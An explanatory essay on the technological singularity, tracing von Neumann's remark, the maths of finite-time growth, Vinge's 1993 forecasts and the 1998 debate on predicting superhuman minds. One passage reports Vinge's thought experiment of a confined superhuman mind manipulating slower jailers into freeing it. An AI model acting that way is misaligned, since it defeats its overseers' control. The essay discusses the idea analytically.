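# Two Meanings of the Technological Singularity: Compounding Change and a Mind Beyond Human Prediction

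## Where the word came from and what it means in mathematics

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history caused by technology. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and people who have since taken it up disagree about what would mark that point. Under one leading definition, the singularity is compounding change, in which each advance speeds up the next until technology has transformed the world. This need not involve a single moment of transition. Under the other, it is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, whose actions people could not predict.

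Whether the singularity has already happened can depend on which definition a speaker uses. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On 22 November 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk posted on X (reproduced in Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*): "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." On a podcast released two weeks later, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) reported this remark in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* and noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

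The claims that the singularity has passed, has arrived, and is about to arrive can each be true, depending on what the word means. If it means compounding change, it may have begun years ago, and someone living through it could fairly say that the point of no return is behind us. If it means the arrival of a superhuman mind, Musk is right provided the systems of November 2026 qualify. If it requires recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI with little or no human direction, "the eve" is a reasonable description, since Altman described full self-improvement on the podcast as a button that people have yet to push.

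### The remark Ulam recorded

The word appears in a memorial article for John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and the first electronic computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

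The remark claims only that technology and ways of life are changing faster and faster, and that at some point human affairs in their present form will have to stop. The qualifier "as we know them" leaves room for human affairs to continue in some other form. The remark gives no date and doesn't mention a superhuman mind. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, the paper that made such a mind the dividing line, and concedes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress.

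It is also unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, about his fear that people might stop valuing abstract science, but uses none in the sentence about the singularity. In a covering letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though with time left for changes. That is a reason for caution about any theory that depends on the exact phrasing.

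Still, both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term. In the theory of functions of a complex variable, it means a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. In every neighborhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. (The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0.) Nobody can now say whether Ulam meant the phrase strictly. If he did, it describes orderly behavior breaking down, which is different from a number growing without limit. He did borrow from that branch of mathematics on the next page, where he likens von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics before the Second World War and the fighting during it were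 correct, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

### An infinity and a horizon

Later writers attached two pictures to the word. They often run together, and they suggest different things.

One meaning of "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) gives the definition that matters for growth: a quantity has a singularity at a finite time t\* if it goes to infinity as time approaches t\*.

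The other comes from black holes. Vinge's first article on the subject, in 1983, compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, quotes the line. The center is also a singularity in the mathematical sense, because general relativity gives an infinite curvature of space-time there. The event horizon is a surface away from the center that no light can escape from within, and nothing is infinite on it. A traveler falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

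A horizon can stand for a traveler's point of no return or for the limit of what someone outside can see. Klainerman explains the metaphor in the first sense, which also fits Altman's "the takeoff has started". The second sense gives the idea of a prediction horizon, the point in the future past which a given observer cannot usefully foresee events.

Infinite growth in a quantity and a prediction horizon for an observer do not imply each other. Anyone with the formula for a curve that runs to infinity can compute its height at any moment before it gets there. And a world could become impossible to foresee even if every measurable quantity in it grew at only 2% a year, because minds that nobody understands were making the decisions.

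The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a case in which both pictures apply at once, to different people. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of minds running on ever faster computers while ordinary humans watch from outside. The outsiders see thought speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise, but only to a certain point. After a brief period, the two groups can no longer communicate intelligently, so any runaway growth happens inside the society and the outsiders never witness a true singularity of intelligence.

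The geometry of a black hole also makes Altman's two statements consistent. A traveler crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity at the center, so one can be past the event horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026. It is unclear whether Altman chose his words with that in mind.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, although people often call the technological singularity "exponential" (Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway").

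Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate:

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀e^(kt)

Here x is the quantity, x₀ its starting value and k the growth rate. The doubling time is constant, and x is finite at every date, however remote. No point on the curve is special. The "knee" where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes, and from any point the past looks flat and the future steep.

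Hyperbolic growth means that the percentage rate itself rises with size:

dx/dt = kx^(1+a), with a greater than 0

The growth rate is now kx^a, so a bigger x grows faster in percentage terms as well as in absolute ones. Solving the equation gives

x = x₀ / (1 − a·g·t)^(1/a)

where g = kx₀^a is the growth rate at the start. The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes, and at t\* = 1/(a·g) it reaches zero. At that moment x is infinite.

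If two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 5% a year, and a = 1 for the hyperbolic one, the hyperbolic formula simplifies to x = 20/(20 − t).

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 | 1,000% |
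| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After five years the exponential and hyperbolic quantities differ by only about 4%, but after 20 years the exponential one has grown about 2.7-fold and the hyperbolic one has diverged to infinity. The exponential quantity doubles every 13.9 years. The hyperbolic one takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, and these intervals add up to exactly 20 years. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the exponential is a straight line, while the hyperbola keeps bending upward.

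The exponent a strongly affects when the curve reaches infinity. With a = 0.1 and the same 5% start, it doesn't reach infinity until year 200, and after 20 years it is at 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date for any a above zero, however small, but never does if a is zero.

The date of the singularity also depends on the starting value. If the a = 1 example starts at 2 instead of 1, with k unchanged, the solution becomes infinite after 10 years. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette use the same equation in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and call its singularity "movable" for this reason. They also give a related equation whose solution stays finite at the critical time while its growth rate goes to infinity, so a mathematical singularity does not require the quantity itself to become infinite.

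### The halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the same arithmetic into the discussion of AI with his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the essay's central passage and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that machines as capable as human researchers take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, because after each term is added, the total falls short of 4 by exactly that term. Infinitely many doublings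 therefore fit into four years. "Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'," Yudkowsky (1996) wrote of this result in a mailing-list post that November.

This is hyperbolic growth with a = 1, taken in steps. If the machines speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the infinity comes after about 2.9 years. In *Financial bubbles* (2014), Sornette and Peter Cauwels work through a version without computers, in which a population starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate doubles each time its size does. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.3 years, 8.7 years and so on, for a total of 69.3 years.

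Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone would be enough to overcome any task, however its difficulty grew. The series does not support that, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each doubling required twice as much work as the last, each would still take two calendar years and growth would be only exponential. If the work increased faster than that, progress would slow down.

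By September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) was calling the series an illustration of positive feedback and saying it was not plausible as an actual scenario, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. The series also gives no calendar date for a singularity, because it starts only when machines match human researchers. Yudkowsky's forecast of a singularity by 2021 came from extrapolating hardware trends, as Chalmers notes. He had dropped both the estimate and the argument behind it long before 2021, which passed without a singularity.

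### What an infinity in a formula means

Five years after the singularity, at t = 25, the hyperbolic formula from the table gives −4. Nobody would take that as a forecast that the quantity will be negative, and the infinity at t = 20 should not be taken as a forecast either. The equation has a sensible solution only before t = 20.

An equation that relates growth only to size, x, leaves out materials, energy, the speed of light and everything else that might hold growth back or redirect it. These omissions may not matter while x is small, but at least one of them must matter as x approaches infinity, because the amounts available are finite. Chalmers makes this point about the speed-up of thinking machines, arguing that even in a classical universe, finite energy would prevent the process from continuing without limit.

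Researchers who work with these equations mostly read the infinities this way. Bellina and colleagues quote the economist Roger Koppl and his co-authors, who write that a singularity would mark "the point at which our model no longer applies". *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009), a study of population models, treats the divergence as a sign of a change to a different regime, in which other mechanisms dominate. Sornette and Cauwels add that in real life the change would come slightly before the mathematical date. Many physicists similarly regard the center of a black hole as the place where general relativity stops applying.

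Bellina and colleagues also urge caution about the date. The infinity exists only when time is continuous. Applying the a = 1 rule once a year instead, adding 5% of x² each time, gives an x of about 9.6 after 20 years and about 2,070 after 25. That growth is explosive, but x is finite in every year. They also warn against inferring from the divergence that a slowdown must be near, since the equation doesn't include the limits that would cause one. The continuous formula has to fail by year 20, but it doesn't indicate whether a plateau, a crash or some new kind of growth would follow.

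## Vinge's 1993 paper: a superhuman mind as the dividing line

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity by the arrival of a superhuman mind. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he lived from 1944 to 2024 and taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. Both jobs shaped his idea. He based his predicted dates for the singularity on trends in computer hardware, and he first noticed that he could not foresee what would come after it while writing stories.

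Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, reprinted in part in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled thinking then that things would be very different soon after anyone made a human-equivalent intelligence. He thought that what followed would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

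A 900-word article in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983. Besides making the comparison with a black hole, Vinge complained that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible".

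His 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* uses that device, with a plague war in place of a nuclear one. Broderick (2001) recounts in *Excerpts from The Spike* that the war comes at the turn of the millennium and sets progress back, but the singularity still arrives shortly after 2210. The novel never shows the event. Its characters, sealed in stasis at the time, emerge to find everyone else gone and argue about why. In the afterword, Vinge apologized for having AI advance at "what I suspect is a snail's pace". He needed civilization to last long enough for a plot. He told readers that, without such a war, they would come to understand the singularity "by living through it".

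### From four routes to a runaway

Ten years after the *Omni* article, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the full argument at a NASA symposium. (*Technological Singularity* is a slightly changed version for a magazine.) He expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways to get there:

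- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Any of these would count as the arrival of a superhuman mind, so Vinge's singularity doesn't require AI. He gave no test for telling when a network, or a person with a good computer interface, has become superhuman.

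Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. That reason is weaker than it seems, because anything that stopped computer hardware from improving would hold back all four. He noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in comments he added to the paper in 2003, he wrote that the biological route does too, indirectly.

Vinge argued that progress will be much faster once a superhuman mind exists, and that it should include the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had made this argument in 1965. Vinge supports it with a comparison to evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which a design is tested only by whether the creatures that have it live or die. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and drop a bad idea before acting on it,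 so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a difference as radical as the one between humans and the lower animals.

That last step is less certain than the one before it, because foresight was a new ability, whereas faster simulation extends an ability people already have. A large enough gain in speed could still transform the world, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a different kind of mind.

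Later in the paper, Vinge drew this distinction himself while discussing whether people could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked the reader to imagine being under house arrest, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the jailers.

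Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such an entity would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own thought. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. He found it hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, but gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and suggested that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

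Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to fit a problem. He thought such a world would be too different to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds.

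### Two essences

Vinge found von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" while looking for precursors, and he used it to explain his own idea. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote after quoting it. Without that, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this point he cited *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent that predicted an end of progress. Stent had acknowledged that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his prediction.

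The line about a glut implies that technological progress alone does not meet Vinge's definition. If technology compounded for another century, bringing cheap energy, long lives and factories in orbit, but ordinary human minds remained the best there are, human affairs as von Neumann knew them might well have ended, but Vinge's singularity would not have happened. If one laboratory built a superhuman mind during a decade of slow growth, that would be his singularity, or at least the start of it.

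In the *Locus* interview, Vinge said that he and von Neumann differed on the cause. He understood von Neumann to mean that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, and said "that much is like what I was saying". Vinge expected this because technology would create something smarter than humans. He was reading a little into von Neumann's remark, since Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as we know them, not that nobody could know what would replace them.

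The rest of the 1993 paper does not keep strictly to this definition. Vinge began with the acceleration of technological progress, which he called "the central feature of this century". He expected developments that people had thought a million years away to arrive within the next hundred, and he compared the approach of the singularity to a shock wave that comes closer as a flow speeds up. Several pages after naming superhumanity, a kind of mind, as the essence of the singularity, he applied the same word to a process, "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

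Vinge also defined the singularity by what people can know, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out specifically what technology may do, were perhaps the first to sense this limit, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. Even interplanetary empires, let alone galactic ones, now seemed to belong to a posthuman era.

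In Vinge's account, a superhuman mind sets off runaway improvement, and people can't predict what comes after. But the superhuman mind, the runaway and the unpredictability don't have to occur together. A superhuman mind might find it very hard to design a better one, in which case there would be no runaway. People also fail to foresee many things that ordinary human minds bring about.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, in the sense of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, in the sense of a place where the rules profoundly change. His use of the word did not require any quantity to become infinite.

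Other people could easily conflate the two meanings. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, Stewart Brand explained the singularity as technologies accelerating themselves until the other side of the transformation is unknowable. He added only afterward that AI would drive it, whereas Vinge would have put AI first.

### A date without an aftermath

Vinge was precise about when he expected the singularity, gave some detail about the lead-up and how the idea might fail, and wrote little about what would come afterward.

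Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave calendar years because a friendly critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. He didn't attach a probability, and he based the timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He described an August 1992 workshop where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range.

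The paper also contains a tighter forecast. Vinge believed that greater-than-human intelligence would be created "during the next thirty years", but that period ended in March 2023 without such an intelligence. He later defended the range ending in 2030 instead.

Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. People in other creative fields would face the same problem as science-fiction writers. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce everything visible. The singularity would have a growing presence in human affairs until the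 idea of it became commonplace.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could put the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years, so the shortfall alone would only delay the Singularity until the 2040s. Vinge's failure case also requires chip design to become too complex to automate and hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful machines that they couldn't improve further. No machine wakes up, there is no runaway, and the result looks like a golden age that is also "an end of progress".

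By 2003 Vinge had decided that this left out the strongest objection, which was about software. People might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize it into anything superhuman. He turned the worry into a half-joking law, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, H:

E = c log H

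Here c is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same amount to E. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves only linearly, and so does what people can do with the chips. Vinge suggested watching how well people managed large software projects and how far they got in applying biological models to massively parallel computers.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for the time after the singularity, and he chose the rise of humankind. He listed possibilities ranging from human extinction to a golden age with near-immortality, but he didn't say which to expect.

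### The symptoms in late 2026

The notion has become commonplace, as the announcements by Musk and Altman show. Automation has also reached more skilled work. Vinge credited the tools of 1993 with removing "low-level drudgery", whereas AI systems now write working software and prove research-level theorems. His claim about a shrinking productive elite is harder to judge, because he never said how small the elite would have to be or how many people would have to lose their work.

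The other symptoms are even vaguer. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a new idea took about eighteen months to catch on, compared with decades when he began writing, but he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. For science fiction, Vinge (2005) later estimated in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had posthuman or transhuman characters in the background.

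The failure Vinge described hasn't happened. The clock speeds of individual processors stalled in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but engineers kept adding computing power by running many processors in parallel. That hardware turned out to suit neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain and which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. This is close to the second trend Vinge said to watch. It also offered a way around his worry about software, since nobody has to program a trained network's behavior by hand.

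Vinge thought the event that set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic". This guess looks doubtful so far, because the models of the 2020s have improved in public, one release after another.

A more serious problem is that most of these symptoms would appear under either meaning of the singularity. If technology compounded without producing a superhuman mind, automation would still reach higher-level jobs and ideas would still spread faster. Even a forecaster who saw every symptom could not conclude that a superhuman mind was near. The runaway would be better evidence, but by Altman's account people have yet to start full self-improvement, and four years remain in Vinge's range.

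### Vinge's later revisions

Vinge returned to the forecast several times and never changed the dates. He called them reasonable in 2003 and stood by 2030 in *Signs of the Singularity*, a June 2008 essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered that it was, provided no great catastrophe came first. This condition makes the forecast harder to refute, but it is fair for someone who took nuclear war seriously.

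Vinge was more cautious about forecasting methods than his fixed dates suggest. At the USENIX conference in 2005, he advised programmers not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, but to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. This advice is hard to reconcile with his own range of dates, which he had based largely on one trend.

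He followed his own advice in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He defined it as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and said that events beyond it are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Because the definition says "every", Musk's announcement of November 2026 would be premature if people were still better than AI at even one kind of intellectual or creative work.

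Vinge also imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which the singularity still hasn't happened by 2040. In this scenario, software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better hardware falls because no one can use it, and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.

After that, he thought the nuclear standoff could return and end badly, civilization could settle into a long golden age, or it could go through repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He said planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal in such a world, whereas a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

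The 2008 essay dealt more with how the singularity might arrive. Vinge added a fifth route, a "Digital Gaia" in which networks of tiny embedded processors amount to a superhuman being. He admitted that if humanity and the internet together became the superhuman entity, people might keep arguing about whether the singularity had happened.

He also considered the opposite extreme. In a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and "transforms the world" within hours. To support this possibility, he cited how fast malicious software can spread and, again, the rise of humans among the animals. Neither is strong evidence, because a computer worm copies itself quickly without getting any smarter, and the rise of humans took far longer.

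### Setting initial conditions

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that each advance in automation brought such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. He expected the same competition to undermine safeguards, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and people would favor the more dangerous version.

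Vinge still thought people had some influence, because they would start the process. He wrote that even the largest avalanche begins with small things, and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions".

Vinge's main practical suggestion was to pay more attention to intelligence amplification, which means using computers and networks to make people more capable. He expected this to be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision software that both gives guidance to its user and takes it, and network access for people away from their desks, which smartphones now commonly provide.

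Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he admitted he couldn't show that it was. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years to be competitive, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might be more benign.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave amplification a more definite purpose. If researchers' own abilities grew along with the technology, they might keep up with events and retain some control. A friend had warned him that people would keep their violent evolutionary inheritance as they grew more capable. To reduce that danger, he wanted public research to be strongly encouraged and to benefit as many people as possible. He distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard one that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. His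 advice would help most in a soft takeoff, but he saw reasons to consider a hard one plausible, even likely.

At either speed, steering requires some idea of how choices made before the singularity would affect what comes after. Vinge conceded that, as with avalanches, "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". If people understand the world beyond the singularity no better than a flatworm understands opera, they seem to have no basis for preferring one nudge to another. Yet Vinge clearly preferred public research to secret military projects and a gradual transition to an abrupt one. Whether he had grounds for these preferences depends on how much people can predict about a mind smarter than their own, which he and his critics debated in 1998.

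## The 1998 debate: can people predict a smarter mind?

Vinge wanted people to steer toward a good singularity, yet he called what lay beyond it unknowable. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate that challenged this combination of views. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the singularity covered so many ideas that people rarely examined any one for long. He invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson also invited I. J. Good and Gunther Stent, whose work Vinge had drawn on in 1993, but neither wrote a comment.

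### Why a smarter mind might be unpredictable

Vinge traced the problem to a rejection letter. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee that gains intelligence through a link to a computer, and the obvious sequel was about the first human to do the same. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, he recalled trying something similar, only for the magazine editor John Campbell to write back: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character a cleverer plan than the author is able to think of. (Authors can cheat a little, by spending a month on something the character works out in a second, but that only imitates speed.)

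steven0461's 2012 LessWrong wiki entry, *Event Horizon Thesis*, gives the general argument that no human can always predict what a superintelligence would do. Anyone who could always make that prediction could also do the same things, and so would be a superintelligence too, which no human is.

If you knew exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would move in every position, you could play at least as well by copying it, so a weaker player can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to settings too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, a child can learn the best move in every position, and a superintelligence could not find a better one.

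A reader of that entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict its moves exactly. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined as many as 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its play. The argument therefore concerns people who have no machines to help them and need the answer in time to use it. For what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run faster, lack of time may be the only obstacle to prediction.

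Vinge also made a different and more worrying argument, comparing humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. A goldfish can't guess which route its owner will take to work because it has no concept of a route or of work, and more time would not help.

### Bostrom's three-way split

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, complained that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three things. He called them Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of superhuman minds) and Unpredictability (a point beyond which people can foresee almost nothing). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, it was unclear whether there would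 have been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but he wanted it settled so that people didn't misunderstand one another.

Vinge answered part of it in his replies. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence", which leaves the superhuman mind as the core of his concept. He kept Unpredictability but restated it.

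Bostrom's main objection was to Unpredictability, which he read as claiming that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell what any present action would lead to. They would have no grounds for choosing between secret and public research, or between a careful project and a reckless one.

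One of the other commenters came close to accepting that conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18, wrote that he couldn't model the singularity, that giving an AI arbitrary goals was "a hideously bad idea", and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He wanted the singularity to arrive as soon as possible because he thought superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. That is a bold prediction about minds smarter than his own. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the piece but distrusted his own reaction. He noted that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

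Transpolitica's later *What is the Singularity?* defends acting despite unpredictability. It compares the singularity to a powerful nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay. The bomb is an urgent problem for everyone near it, even though nobody can predict when it will go off. The comparison doesn't answer Bostrom's question. People know what a nuclear bomb does and which direction to run, but he was asking how anyone could choose a direction without that kind of knowledge.

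Bostrom thought people could predict quite a lot. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, people could use economics to predict some of their behavior. He also argued that the makers of the first superintelligence could influence its values, and that its advanced technology would then let it remake the world to suit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out the world that each would lead to. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because events, once on a path toward one of these worlds, would follow it to the end.

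The track hypothesis assumes that the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values, such as one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He thought it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. But someone could build one by accident, and if such mistakes are likely, knowing what influential people want is much less useful for predicting the outcome.

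Anders Sandberg, another commenter, had divided the subject differently, into a "Transcension" in which people become something more than human, an inflection point at which progress starts to slow down, and a wall beyond which things are too strange to predict. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because discussions of it often ended with someone declaring that nobody could predict anything about the world afterward.

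### Fog instead of a wall

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what it would mean for the future to be unpredictable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very likely would. Predicting, in this sense, means giving some futures a higher probability than others. The world after the singularity would have to be extraordinarily obscure for people to have no grounds for doing that.

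Nielsen also pointed to things a superintelligence could not do. Signaling faster than light would allow messages to the past, and is very likely impossible. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics dating from the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists had proved that no efficient method exists for a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, even on a quantum computer. Vinge had suggested that any goal humans could state, and whose success they could measure, might be attainable after the singularity. He conceded that these were good counterexamples. However, these limits don't help much with planning. Nielsen described such limits as "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social and political institutions would evolve.

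Hanson challenged the goldfish analogy because he doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one baffling to those far below it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Humans, unlike goldfish, are on the general side. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, so we can infer little from its failure about how well people would understand a posthuman.

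Hanson argued that how well one mind understands another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds in general. People already have several sciences of the mind, and if the best account of a posthuman required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He also noted that groups of people understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with "no sharp horizon".

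Damien Sullivan went further. A person with enough time and memory can carry out any procedure that a computer can, so he thought the difference between a posthuman and a human might be like that between a fast computer with a large memory and a slow one with a small memory, not like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He added that he might never know if he was wrong.

The problem with this argument is the condition "given enough time and memory". A person working through Deep Blue's program on paper meets Sullivan's conditions but would still lose on time, because the calculation would take tens of thousands of years. That person could also carry out every step correctly without learning why the final move is good. Hanson's argument is better because an explanation can reduce a long calculation to an idea that a person can use. But it depends on the posthuman's thoughts having short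 explanations and on somebody being willing to give them.

### Insects and observers

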